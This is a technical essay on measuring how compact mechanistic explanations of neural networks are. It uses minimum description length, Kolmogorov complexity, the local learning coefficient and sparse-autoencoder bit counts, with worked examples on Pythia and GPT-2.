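# Measuring how compact a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is

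## Mechanistic explanations and description length: the basic ideas

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network explains the network's behaviour in terms of the internal parts that produce it and how they interact. Training determines what those parts do, not a programmer, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability have to work out the explanation afterwards. Their explanations vary enormously in size. Description length measures this size as the number of bits needed to send a description to a receiver who shares the code. The idea comes from statistics and information theory, where it is used to compare rival explanations of a set of data.

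### Inside a language model

Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which take in text and predict what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The model combines the text with these weights layer by layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next. A forward pass is one complete run from tokens to prediction.

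Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a transformer as reading from and writing to a shared running sum, the residual stream. Attention heads mostly carry information from one position in the text to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position separately. Because every part adds its output to the same sum, researchers can ask what each part contributed.

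A forward pass outputs a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The loss on each token is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits. For example, if the model gave the three tokens that actually followed probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, their losses are 1, 3 and 2 bits, and the average is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, per token. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token.

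Ablation is the standard way to find out which parts of a network matter. The researcher removes a part, or replaces its output with a default value such as its average over many texts, and runs the forward pass again. If the loss on some kind of text barely changes, the rest of the network can process that text about as well without the part. A circuit is a subset of the parts and connections that suffices for a given behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behaviour remains.

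Circuits for comparable behaviours can differ greatly in size. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) revisits a well-known 2022 circuit that a model uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. The circuit contains over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao's team at OpenAI now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easy to take apart, which Gao grants makes the comparison harder. Some of the reduction in size therefore comes from the new networks rather than the explanations.

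An explanation also needs more than a list of parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those hypotheses. One of its examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The very short rule "add the numbers and keep the remainder" describes what such a network should output, but the network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. A short explanation can fit the outputs, as this rule does, and still lack mechanistic faithfulness, which requires agreement with the internal computation as well.

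### Why size enters the argument

Researchers disagree on whether anyone can fully explain a large model. Gao defends the attempt, but grants that success "might not even be possible" and that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it turned away from that goal, and says that near-complete reverse-engineering is far from achievable. One of its reasons is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers ablate one part, making the results of the experiment unclear. A commenter under Gao's post calls full human understanding unattainable because the world is very detailed, models inherit much of that detail, and no human can hold all of it in mind.

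A network's weights, together with the rules for a forward pass, already give an exact account of it, because they reproduce every output. Nobody is satisfied with that account, since it is as long as the network. The dispute over whether an explanation is "attainable" must therefore be about a much shorter account that is still accurate enough, and "attainable" has no definite meaning until someone says how to measure an account's length.

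### Codes and bits

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, to each symbol a sender might use. When a message contains several symbols, the receiver has to know where one codeword stops and the next begins. With the codewords a = 0, b = 10 and c = 01, the string 010 could mean a followed by b, or c followed by a. Changing c to 11 removes the ambiguity, because no codeword is then the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix codes, and description length always refers to them.

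A prefix code can have only a few short codewords. If a has the single-bit codeword 0, every other codeword has to start with 1. The exact constraint is the Kraft inequality, under which a prefix code with codeword lengths L exists only if the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords is at most 1. In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so no codeword can be added. The terms in this sum behave like probabilities. Any probability distribution yields a code in which an event of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits, and any prefix code implies a distribution. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) calls this correspondence its most important observation. Rounding to whole bits adds little, since a long message can be encoded as a single unit, with at most one bit lost over the whole message.

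If events occur with probabilities P, a code built from P has a shorter average length than a code built from any other distribution. A language model's cross-entropy loss can therefore also be read as a code length. A token to which the model assigns probability p adds log2(1/p) bits to the loss, and sending that token to someone who has the same model takes the same number of bits, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. At a loss of 3 nats per token, sending a 1,000-token text takes about 4,330 bits, compared with 15,600 for a model that assigns every token the same probability.

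### Minimum description length

The receiver in that last example already had the model. Where the receiver does not, an honest count has to include the cost of sending it. This is the step that leads to the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put it broadly as the claim that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of them; they point to Grünwald's book of 2007 for the detailed account. The earliest and simplest version uses a two-part code, a message that first sends a hypothesis M and then sends whatever M leaves undetermined about the data D:

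L(D) = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data D given M. If M assigns probabilities, L(D|M) is log2(1/P(D|M)), the total loss of M on the data. The best hypothesis under MDL is the one that minimizes L(M) + L(D|M).

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the results of 1,000 coin tosses, 200 of which came up heads. At one bit per toss, this takes 1,000 bits. Alternatively, the sender can first state the number of heads, which takes log2(1,001), or about 10 bits, because the number lies between 0 and 1,000. Both sides then use a code in which heads has probability 1/5. Each head needs log2(5) = 2.32 bits and each tail log2(5/4) = 0.32 bits, so the sequence takes 200 × 2.32 + 800 × 0.32, or about 722 bits. The whole message takes about 732 bits.

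| Hypothesis sent | L(M), bits | L(D\|M), bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Heads has probability 1/5 | 10 | 722 | 732 |
| One probability after a head, another after a tail | 20 | about 721 | about 741 |
| The full sequence, written out | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The table omits the bit or two needed to specify the kind of hypothesis. In the third row, the probability of heads depends on the previous toss. This requires an extra number, which takes 10 bits to state. If the tosses are in fact independent, the extra number only fits accidents of the sample and saves less than one bit on average. The last row fits the data perfectly but explains nothing. Stating a bias doesn't always shorten the total description. With 500 heads, it would add 10 bits and save none.

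The precision used to state a parameter is also part of the trade-off, and ten bits is more than the bias needs. Grünwald points out that a precision of about 1/√n is enough for n observations. Here that means steps of roughly 0.03, which take closer to 5 bits, and the coarser value lengthens the rest of the message by about a bit at most.

Description length can also compare hypotheses that aren't statistical, such as grammars. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny counts symbols instead of bits. His first example is six short strings in an unknown language. A plain list of them takes 25 symbols, while a grammar in the same notation, with rules for which letters combine, would take 31. With six more strings of the same kind, the list grows to 49 symbols, but a grammar needs only 39. His second example is 1,000 verb–noun pairs with their meanings, all regular except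 "kick bucket", which means to die. The full table takes 18,000 symbols. A general rule, plus a few separate lines for the verb "kick", the noun "bucket" and the idiom, takes fewer than 300, not counting the fixed machinery that interprets the rules. Stating a pattern shortens the description only when the pattern covers enough cases.

L(M) is the awkward term in the formula because a probabilistic hypothesis determines the code for the data, but nothing comparable determines the code for the hypotheses themselves. As Grünwald says, the same hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and quite a short one under another. The sender must at least choose the code before seeing the data. Otherwise the codeword 1 could stand for the observed sequence of 1,000 tosses, and the description length would be one bit. Later versions of MDL remove much of the arbitrariness for well-behaved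 families of statistical models. A mechanistic explanation of a network does not belong to such a family, so anyone who quotes its length in bits has to say which code they used.

### Kolmogorov complexity

One way to avoid choosing a particular code is to allow every description that a computer can follow. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. A string that repeats 0001 2,500 times has 10,000 symbols but very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. The first 10,000 digits of π look random but also have a short program. The outcomes of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Whatever the description method, at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings of a given length can have descriptions more than k bits shorter than themselves.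 Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

An object's complexity depends on the programming language used, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This is because one can write an interpreter for language B in language A and put it in front of any B program. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, the shortest A program for any object is at most 100,000 bits longer than the shortest B program. That difference is negligible for an object of many billions of bits. But it is far larger than the 1,000 bits needed to record the 1,000 coin tosses, so two people who prefer different languages could disagree completely about which short sequences are simple.

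Another difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on the string's complexity, but no general procedure can confirm that a given program is the shortest. Failing to find a short explanation therefore does not by itself prove that none exists.

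Practical MDL uses description languages weak enough that one can always calculate the shortest description length. Grünwald acknowledges that some regular data will look irregular as a result, because the chosen language cannot express the regularity. Any vocabulary researchers choose for describing a network has the same limitation.

### What "compact" runs together

People may mean any of three things when they call an explanation compact, and an explanation can be compact in one sense but not in another.

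How long is it? This is L(M), and it has an answer once someone has fixed a code.

An explanation's length means very little without a measure of how much it accounts for, since an explanation that accounts for nothing can be as short as one likes. The statement that heads comes up one time in five takes 10 bits and leaves 722 bits unexplained. For networks, the usual scores compare losses. One such score, loss recovered, is the share of the gap between an ablated baseline's loss and the full model's loss that the explanation closes. A Google DeepMind team that spent much of 2024 improving scores of this kind asks what can be learned from an error that is lower but still above zero, and reports no clear answer.

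Neither number measures whether a person can use the explanation. A short program can compute the digits of π exactly, yet someone who has read it still cannot name the ten-thousandth digit without a long calculation. A good file compressor would shorten a network's weights but make them harder for a person to understand. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network by what a person can do with knowledge of its mechanisms, such as predict its behaviour on arbitrary inputs or control it more precisely. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit an explanation to a receiver who is assumed to have unlimited time and computing power.

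## What is being described: the weights, the activations or the computation

The length of a description in bits depends on what is being described. For a neural network, this could be at least three things: its weights, its activations on a dataset, or the trace, which records every multiplication and addition the network performs on every text. An explanation can be far shorter than the trace but longer than the weights, so the claim that it compresses "the network" is ambiguous.

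### Three objects and their sizes

If a transformer has 67 million weights of 16 bits each, they occupy about 1.07 billion bits, or 134 megabytes, regardless of what text the network processes.

The size of the activations depends on the length of the text. Suppose the transformer has four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers, 3,072 neurons in each MLP and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for a total of about 67 million weights. Recording the residual stream and the MLP neurons at every layer takes 4 × (768 + 3,072) = 15,360 numbers per token, or about 246,000 bits at 16 bits each. After 4,400 tokens, the length of a long magazine article, this record takes more bits than the weights. A record covering the training data would be far longer, since a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per weight, which here means 1.34 billion tokens.

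A forward pass uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 134 million results. At 16 bits each, a trace of these results for a single token takes 2.1 billion bits, twice the size of the weights.

| Object | Bits per token | Bits for 1.34 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | – | 1.07 × 10^9 |
| Text itself, all tokens equally likely | 15.6 | 2.1 × 10^10 |
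| Activations | 246,000 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Trace | 2.1 × 10^9 | 2.9 × 10^18 |

Anyone who has the weights, the text and the rules for a forward pass can regenerate the activations and the trace exactly. The Kolmogorov complexity of the trace is therefore at most about 22 billion bits, less than a hundred-millionth of its raw length, but the description that achieves this compression is just the network and its text.

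### The weights and the local learning coefficient

The raw size of the weights usually overstates how much information they contain. If a network uses two weights only through their product, doubling one and halving the other doesn't change its output, so a sender can transmit any convenient pair with the same product. Classical MDL assumes that different weights always give different predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with this kind of redundancy.

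Their central quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. For a small tolerance ε, the weight settings that are close to the trained ones and have a loss at most ε higher form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. A network with a lot of redundancy has a small λ, because the region stays large even when ε is small.

In a model with two weights, if the extra loss is the sum of their squared errors, the acceptable region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If one of the weights has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Finding a point in the region takes about λ log2(1/ε) bits. At ε = 1/256, that is 8 bits for the disc and 4 for the strip. A more degenerate shape, also shown in the paper, has λ = 1/4 and needs 2 bits.

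The theorem in the paper concerns a two-part code whose hypothesis is a probability distribution. The sender and receiver share the network's architecture. They agree on a finite grid of distributions that the architecture can express, and they give a distribution a shorter codeword the more of the weight space produces something close to it. For n independent data points, the whole message exceeds the message of someone who already knew the true distribution by

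λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder,

where m is a whole number that describes the shape of the region more finely. The best grid has a tolerance of order 1/n, since n data points cannot distinguish anything finer.

Without redundancy, λ is half the number of weights. A single parameter with 1,000 observations then takes ½ log2(1,000), or 5 bits, the precision the coin's bias needed. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each chunk of text that fits in the model's context as one data point. The 1.34 billion tokens above, split into chunks of 2,048, make about 650,000 data points. A model of 67 million weights would then need about 10 bits per weight, or 650 million bits, if it had no redundancy, and fewer if it had any.

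The formula also shows when a more complex solution gives a shorter message. Suppose one solution has an LLC of 100 and another has an LLC of 1,000 but saves 0.01 bits per data point. For n data points, the complex one adds 900 × log2(n) bits and saves 0.01n. With a million data points, it adds about 18,000 bits and saves 10,000, so the simple solution gives the shorter message. With ten million, it adds about 21,000 bits and saves 100,000, so the complex solution gives the shorter message.

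Two of the theorem's assumptions fit language badly: that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, and that the data points are independent, which the paper calls a severe theoretical weakness for linguistic applications. The code also identifies only a distribution over outputs, and any weights that produce nearly that distribution are acceptable. Two networks with the same outputs and different internal mechanisms could therefore share a codeword, so a short code doesn't imply that a short, mechanistically faithful explanation exists.

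### How well the coefficient tracks compressibility

Urdshals and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. To estimate the LLC, they took a random walk through weights near the trained values and measured how much the loss rose on average.

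Their main method of compression was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. They found the smallest number of intervals at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. A network that needs more intervals is harder to compress. Within each model, this number rose with the estimated LLC, and linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98 over large ranges of checkpoints.

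The fit is close, though the researchers left some checkpoints out of the fitted lines. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of intervals, whereas the reported lines use the number of intervals itself. A more serious problem is that the LLC rises steadily during training in all but the smallest models. The critical number of intervals rises too, and plotting it against the training step gives similar curves, so other quantities that grow during training might have tracked compressibility as well.

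Other ways of compressing the models were less closely related to the LLC. Factorization replaces a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. A 768 × 3,072 matrix has 2.36 million entries, and a factorization that keeps 300 of its directions has 1.15 million. The share of parameters that a model had to keep under factorization mostly rose with the LLC, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training. Models with a higher LLC tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight, as expected. The relationship was more complicated for noise of a fixed size. Pruning attention heads produced curves too ragged to compare with the LLC.

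The absolute values of the LLC are too low to be believable as sizes. Estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters. An LLC of 500 with 650,000 data points gives a leading term of under 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text, and a dataset a thousand times larger would add only about half as much again. The paper lists these unrealistic values among its open problems and compares only checkpoints of the same model. The evidence supports using the LLC to judge whether a model has become harder to compress during training, but doesn't yet provide a number of bits to compare with the length of an explanation.

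### From memorizing to generalizing

Complexity mostly rises in the Pythia models, but it can rise and then fall in small networks that learn arithmetic. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues) studies networks that first memorize their training examples and only much later generalize to new ones, which is known as grokking. One of the paper's small transformers fitted its training examples in modular arithmetic perfectly after a few hundred steps but did not generalize until around step 100,000.

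To measure complexity, they made the weights as coarse as they could, by rounding and factorization, while keeping the training loss within a fixed tolerance. Then they compressed the weights with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, and measured the file size. The size rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. Networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, never generalized, and their files stayed large. The coarsening matters because trained weights still contain a lot of random noise from their starting values. Without coarsening, the files were more than ten times larger and their size barely changed during training.

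Such a fall is plausible. The full table for addition modulo 97 has 9,409 entries of about 6.6 bits each, or roughly 62,000 bits. A network that memorizes half of the table without finding any pattern has to store about 31,000 bits, which it can discard once it finds the pattern.

The fall in file size is stronger evidence than the peak, because a small file proves that a short description of the coarsened weights exists. The memorizing network may also have had a short description at the peak that gzip missed, since gzip detects little beyond repeated strings. DeMoss and colleagues can only know that the file size is a tighter bound on complexity than the bound without coarsening, though they call it tight.

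The result also comes from a task that a short rule can solve. A language model has to store many facts, and the Pythia measurements show no sign of a similar fall in complexity up to step 90,000.

### Counting the weights' bits through the data

A prequential code can measure the information in a network's weights without sending them. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, the same training procedure and the same inputs, such as a set of photographs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes the first block of labels using the untrained network's probabilities and transmits it. Both sides then train on that block, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next one. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the same final network.

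Suppose four blocks of labels take 1,000, 600, 400 and 300 bits to encode, and the final network could have encoded them all in 900. The 1,400-bit difference, called the regret, is the extra length that comes from learning the network along the way. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that when the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the weights, under a code that the sender and receiver both derive from the training procedure. In their experiments on the labelled image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalization error was above 0.9.

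This count can be far below the raw size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a plain list of the labels takes about 166,000 bits. Given the images and an exactly repeatable training procedure, those bits determine every weight, even if there are millions of them. This description is short because the receiver repeats the training, and it does not explain how the finished network works.

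### What the activations add

A count of the weights doesn't describe what the network does with a particular input. Researchers often study the activations instead, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions, called features, are meant to be easier to interpret than single neurons. A description of one input then consists of the few features active on it.

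Short weights and short activations are different but related properties. Yang and colleagues note that research on neural network compression has developed separately for the two, and they prove an inequality connecting them. The information that activations carry about the training inputs is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the information they would carry if the mapping from inputs to activations were held fixed. The second is at most the expected description length of the weights. Shortening the weights therefore limits only how much the mapping can depend on the training data. A given mapping can still pass on a lot of information about each input, so a network with compact weights can have activations that take many bits to record.

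### The network, or the network and its dataset

If the object being described is the network alone, an SAE usually makes the description longer, because a list of the SAE's dictionary and the connections between its features is longer than a list of the network's neurons and weights. Anyone who wants a shorter description could train a smaller model. Interpretability researchers have argued over whether this counts against SAEs or shows that the network alone is the wrong object to describe.

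Some researchers think a mechanistic explanation should describe the pair (network, dataset), meaning what happens when each input passes through the network, rather than the weights alone. Their argument starts from superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions and keeping only a few active at a time. If a network also computes in superposition, the same weights perform different computations depending on which features the input activates, so the weights by themselves don't reveal which computations take place. The pair is so much larger than the weights that a description of it can be longer than the weights and still be a compression.

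On this view, a smaller model that performs as well as the original isn't a shorter explanation. It presumably does more computation per weight, and a full account of what it does across the dataset is about as long as the original's.

The same view rules out some trivial descriptions. An SAE with a separate feature for every input would need only one active feature at a time, but its dictionary would grow in proportion to the dataset. A good description reuses its parts, so a new text that combines mechanisms already described adds only their names to its length.

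Sceptics accept that the pair is a coherent object but ask what language to describe it in. They consider three options. If any computer program is allowed, some short program will probably beat the SAE description, as the 22-billion-bit description of the trace above suggests. If the language consists of linear maps and length is the number of parameters, the SAE makes the description longer because it adds parameters. The third option is to write the network as a circuit of arithmetic operations and count the connections. This is the most favourable option for SAEs, because features might connect to each other more sparsely than neurons do, but it is unclear whether the SAE version would have fewer connections than even the original network. The argument depends mostly on the words "part", "active" and "compress", none of which has a settled definition here.

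This objection is correct for now, and defenders of the pair concede that they have no formal definition. They also prefer to call what SAEs provide a "description" rather than an "explanation", because an explanation must say what the features mean as well as list them. But their best point, that the weights leave out which computations occur on which inputs, still holds. An explanation that finds this pattern gets no credit for it under a measure based on the weights alone.

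A further disagreement, about how much larger the pair is than the network, arises because "the pair" can mean two different objects. If it means the weights and the text placed side by side, then at 20 training tokens per weight it exceeds the network only by a constant factor, since the text in the example takes about 20 times as many bits as the weights. If it means what each weight does to each token, its size grows with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and in the example it is more than two billion times the size of the weights. Only the second object contains the computation that a mechanistic explanation is about.

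### Blueprint, motion and engine

Some researchers think it is too early to worry about the length of an explanation. They compare themselves to a seventeenth-century scholar looking at a modern car. The scholar needs to learn how an engine turns burning fuel into motion, and doesn't yet need a blueprint of every plate and cable or a debate about how detailed the blueprint should be. For a language model, the equivalent would be a sketch of a program that can talk, which a person could write without training a network to find it.

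This is reasonable to want, and a complete blueprint might not provide it. An account of engines is short and applies to many cars. In MDL terms, it has a small L(M), but it leaves out much about any one car, including most of what a mechanic would need to know.

Those who favour measuring the computation reply that the brute-force description an explanation should shorten is the trace of the network on all its training data, rather than the weights. If the network were a car, the weights would correspond to its blueprint and the trace to a frame-by-frame record of it in motion. A scholar who already accepted that sparks ignite fuel and that burning gas expands could follow this record and become convinced that the car can move. The remaining task would be to make the record short enough for one person to hold in mind. In a neural network, the corresponding basic steps are arithmetic operations,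 which people already understand.

A record of motion also contains regularities that are missing from a parts list. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, each cylinder of a typical car engine completes 1,500 combustion cycles a minute. Anyone trying to shorten the record would describe the cycle once and note how often it repeats, which is close to the account of engines the scholar wanted. Compressing the trace and understanding the principles can therefore produce the same description, provided that the trace consists largely of a few mechanisms used repeatedly.

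The main disagreement is over whether language models meet that condition. Several researchers suspect that a language model is mostly a large collection of separate heuristics, with no engine. As a test case, they point to small models that write simple children's stories, some with a single layer, which people might manage to reverse-engineer completely. One guess is that translating such a model into ordinary code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes. A one-layer model of this kind has 21 million parameters, or 42 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the code could easily be longer than the weights, though it would still be tiny compared with the trace. The claim that a full manual for a ten-terabyte model would also be about ten terabytes is likewise a comparison with the weights.

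### Which object each measure shortens

Most measures of compactness for mechanistic explanations go beyond the weights, and they do so in different ways.

| Measure | What it describes | What makes the description short |
|---|---|---|
| LLC, quantization, compressed file size | The weights | Many settings of the weights work equally well |
| Bits needed to send SAE features | The activations on a dataset | Few features are active on each input |
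| Bits needed to send active weight components | The parts of the weights used on each input | Each input needs few components |
| Size of a circuit | The computation behind one behaviour | Most of the network is irrelevant to that behaviour |
| Length of a proof about performance | The trace over all the inputs the proof covers | One argument covers many inputs at once |

Describing a network by its weight components falls between describing its weights and describing its trace. Episode *41* (2025) of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI safety research, covers a method that Lee Sharkey and four co-authors introduced in "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length". The method splits the weights into simple pieces so that few of them are needed on any one input. The pieces together describe the network, but the number of active pieces depends on the dataset, so the method needs both the weights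 and the trace.

Proofs deal with the trace most directly, since checking every input separately is the longest proof and a good explanation allows a shorter one. In AXRP's episode *40* (2025), the mathematician and computer scientist Jason Gross reports that nonlinearities, the steps whose output is not simply proportional to their input, seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. Two consecutive linear steps collapse into a single matrix that is correct for every input. A nonlinear neuron may pass its signal on for one input and block it for the next, so a layer of 3,072 neurons that can each be on or off has 2^3,072 conceivable patterns. The weights of that layer take the same number of bits however many of those patterns occur, but a description of the computation has to treat them together somehow.

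## Counting the bits of a description in terms of features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by counting the total bits needed to describe activation vectors as lists of features. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error and their L0, the average number of features active on one input position. At a given error, the SAEs with the lowest L0 have enormous dictionaries that come close to storing a separate entry for every input. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead look for the shortest description, which they also expect to be easier to interpret.

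### The autoencoder as a message

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a model's activations to a receiver. In GPT-2 small, one activation vector might be the 768 numbers in the residual stream at one token. The SAE's encoder converts them into D strengths, one for each feature, and nearly all of these are zero. The sender transmits only the nonzero strengths and the indices of their features. The receiver has the decoder, a table that gives each feature a direction in the same 768-dimensional space. The receiver multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to approximate the original vector. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a tolerance ε, which limits either the reconstruction error or the rise in the model's loss when the approximation replaces the original during a forward pass.

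This is a two-part code in which the decoder is the hypothesis and the lists of features supply the rest, up to the tolerance. The sender transmits the decoder once but needs a new list for every token, so on a large dataset the lists make up nearly all of the message. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore count only the lists. With B bits for each strength and log2(D) bits to pick one feature out of D, the description length per token is

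DL ≲ L0 × (B + log2 D).

The two factors trade off, because an SAE with a larger dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active features. The penalty for a wide dictionary is mild. With D = 25,000 and B = 7, each active feature takes 21.6 bits, and doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature. The total number of bits therefore falls if L0 drops by more than 4.4%, for example from 65 to below 62. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to budget messages between two AI agents, with 12 bits to identify one of 4,096 entries.

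The formula gives an upper bound, partly because it uses bits to encode the order of the features on the list, which carries no information. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, avoid this by encoding first the number of active features and then which combination of that size is active. For 65 features out of 25,000, this takes about 662 bits, compared with 950 for naming each feature separately. A code with shorter names for common features would save more.

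### Three descriptions of GPT-2's activations

The main worked example uses an open-source SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. It has 25,000 features, and an average token activates 65 of them. Ayonrinde and colleagues round the feature strengths to 8 bits and drop the sign bit, since strengths are never negative, leaving B = 7. They compare this SAE with two extremes: sending the 768 raw activations, and using a one-hot dictionary, which has a separate entry for every activation vector, so that only one feature is active at a time.

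| Description | L0 | D | Bits per token in the paper | Bits per token from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | – | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| One-hot dictionary | 1 | 50,257^128 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The raw activations need no names, so they take 768 × 7 bits. (They can be negative, and a sign bit for each would bring the total to 6,144.)

The figure of 13,993 bits for the one-hot dictionary is a mistake. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the SAE's training text comes in sequences of 128 tokens, so there are 50,257^128 possible sequences. Identifying one takes about 15.6 bits per token, or 1,999 bits in total. The paper multiplies this by the 7 bits for the strength, but the formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits.

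After this correction, the SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but the one-hot dictionary's description is only 1.4 times as long, down from ten times. The raw activations now have the longest description, instead of the one-hot dictionary.

Even that smaller lead depends on the value of D. The paper describes the dictionary as having a row for each activation in the dataset, but setting D to 50,257^128 counts every possible sequence of 128 tokens. A dataset of a billion tokens has at most a billion different activation vectors. Identifying one of them takes 30 bits, and adding 7 bits for the strength brings the one-hot description to 37 bits per token, far less than the SAE's 1,405. Ruling out the one-hot dictionary therefore requires counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, which the bound omits.

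### The cost of the dictionary and of the error

Bloom's dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The SAE saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. Over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds only 0.15 bits per token, so omitting it barely changes the total.

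Leaving the dictionary out of the count is misleading when the dictionary grows with the data. The one-hot dictionary needs 768 new numbers for every token, or 6,144 bits, so its total is about 6,180 bits per token, more than the raw activations take. Comparisons between SAEs of different widths fall between the fixed and growing cases. If doubling Bloom's dictionary cut L0 from 65 to 60, each token's list would be 48 bits shorter, and it would take 3.2 million tokens to offset the extra 154 million bits in the dictionary.

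Ramírez and Sapiro had already counted the dictionary's bits in 2011, in work on small patches of photographs. Their message encodes the dictionary, the strengths, and the error that remains after reconstruction. They state dictionary entries to a precision of 1/√n for n data samples, the same rule that set the precision of the coin's bias. By this rule, a billion tokens would require about 15 bits per entry, and the bits per entry grow only logarithmically with the dataset. They choose the number of entries that gives the shortest total message, so nobody has to set it by hand. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) reported a penalty that reduced both reconstruction error on CIFAR-100 images and the number of dictionary entries used.

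The code for the error matters more for GPT-2. Bloom's SAE explains 93% of the variance in the activations, while the raw activations and the one-hot dictionary lose nothing beyond rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair" for this reason, but a rough calculation suggests that the unfairness is large. If the activations and errors are normally distributed and each of the 768 numbers loses the same share of its variance, removing 93% of the variance shortens the code for each number by ½ log2(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits, or 1,473 bits per token. But a sender who wants the receiver to have the activations at their original precision must also send the list of features, which takes 1,405 bits. The net reduction is about 70 bits out of 5,376, or about 360 with the shorter code for combinations of features.

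Real activations are less uniform than this, so the true figure could be higher or lower. But most of the apparent compression, from 5,376 bits to 1,405, comes from allowing the SAE to lose 7% of the variance. Under the same assumptions, a dense code with the same loss would need roughly 1,473 bits without using any features. The GPT-2 example shows that this SAE's description is shorter than the raw numbers at 7 bits each, but not that features compress the activations better than a dense code of the same accuracy.

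### Choosing an SAE at a fixed error

When all the candidates have the same error, none of them can win by being less accurate. The selection procedure of Ayonrinde and colleagues is built around this requirement:

1. Choose the tolerance ε.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities, and find those that meet the tolerance.
3. Round their strengths more and more coarsely, stopping before the loss exceeds the tolerance.
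4. For each feature, record how often every rounded strength occurs, including zero. Compute the entropy of these frequencies, which is the average number of bits the best code for that feature needs, and add up the entropies of all features.
5. Select the SAE with the smallest sum.

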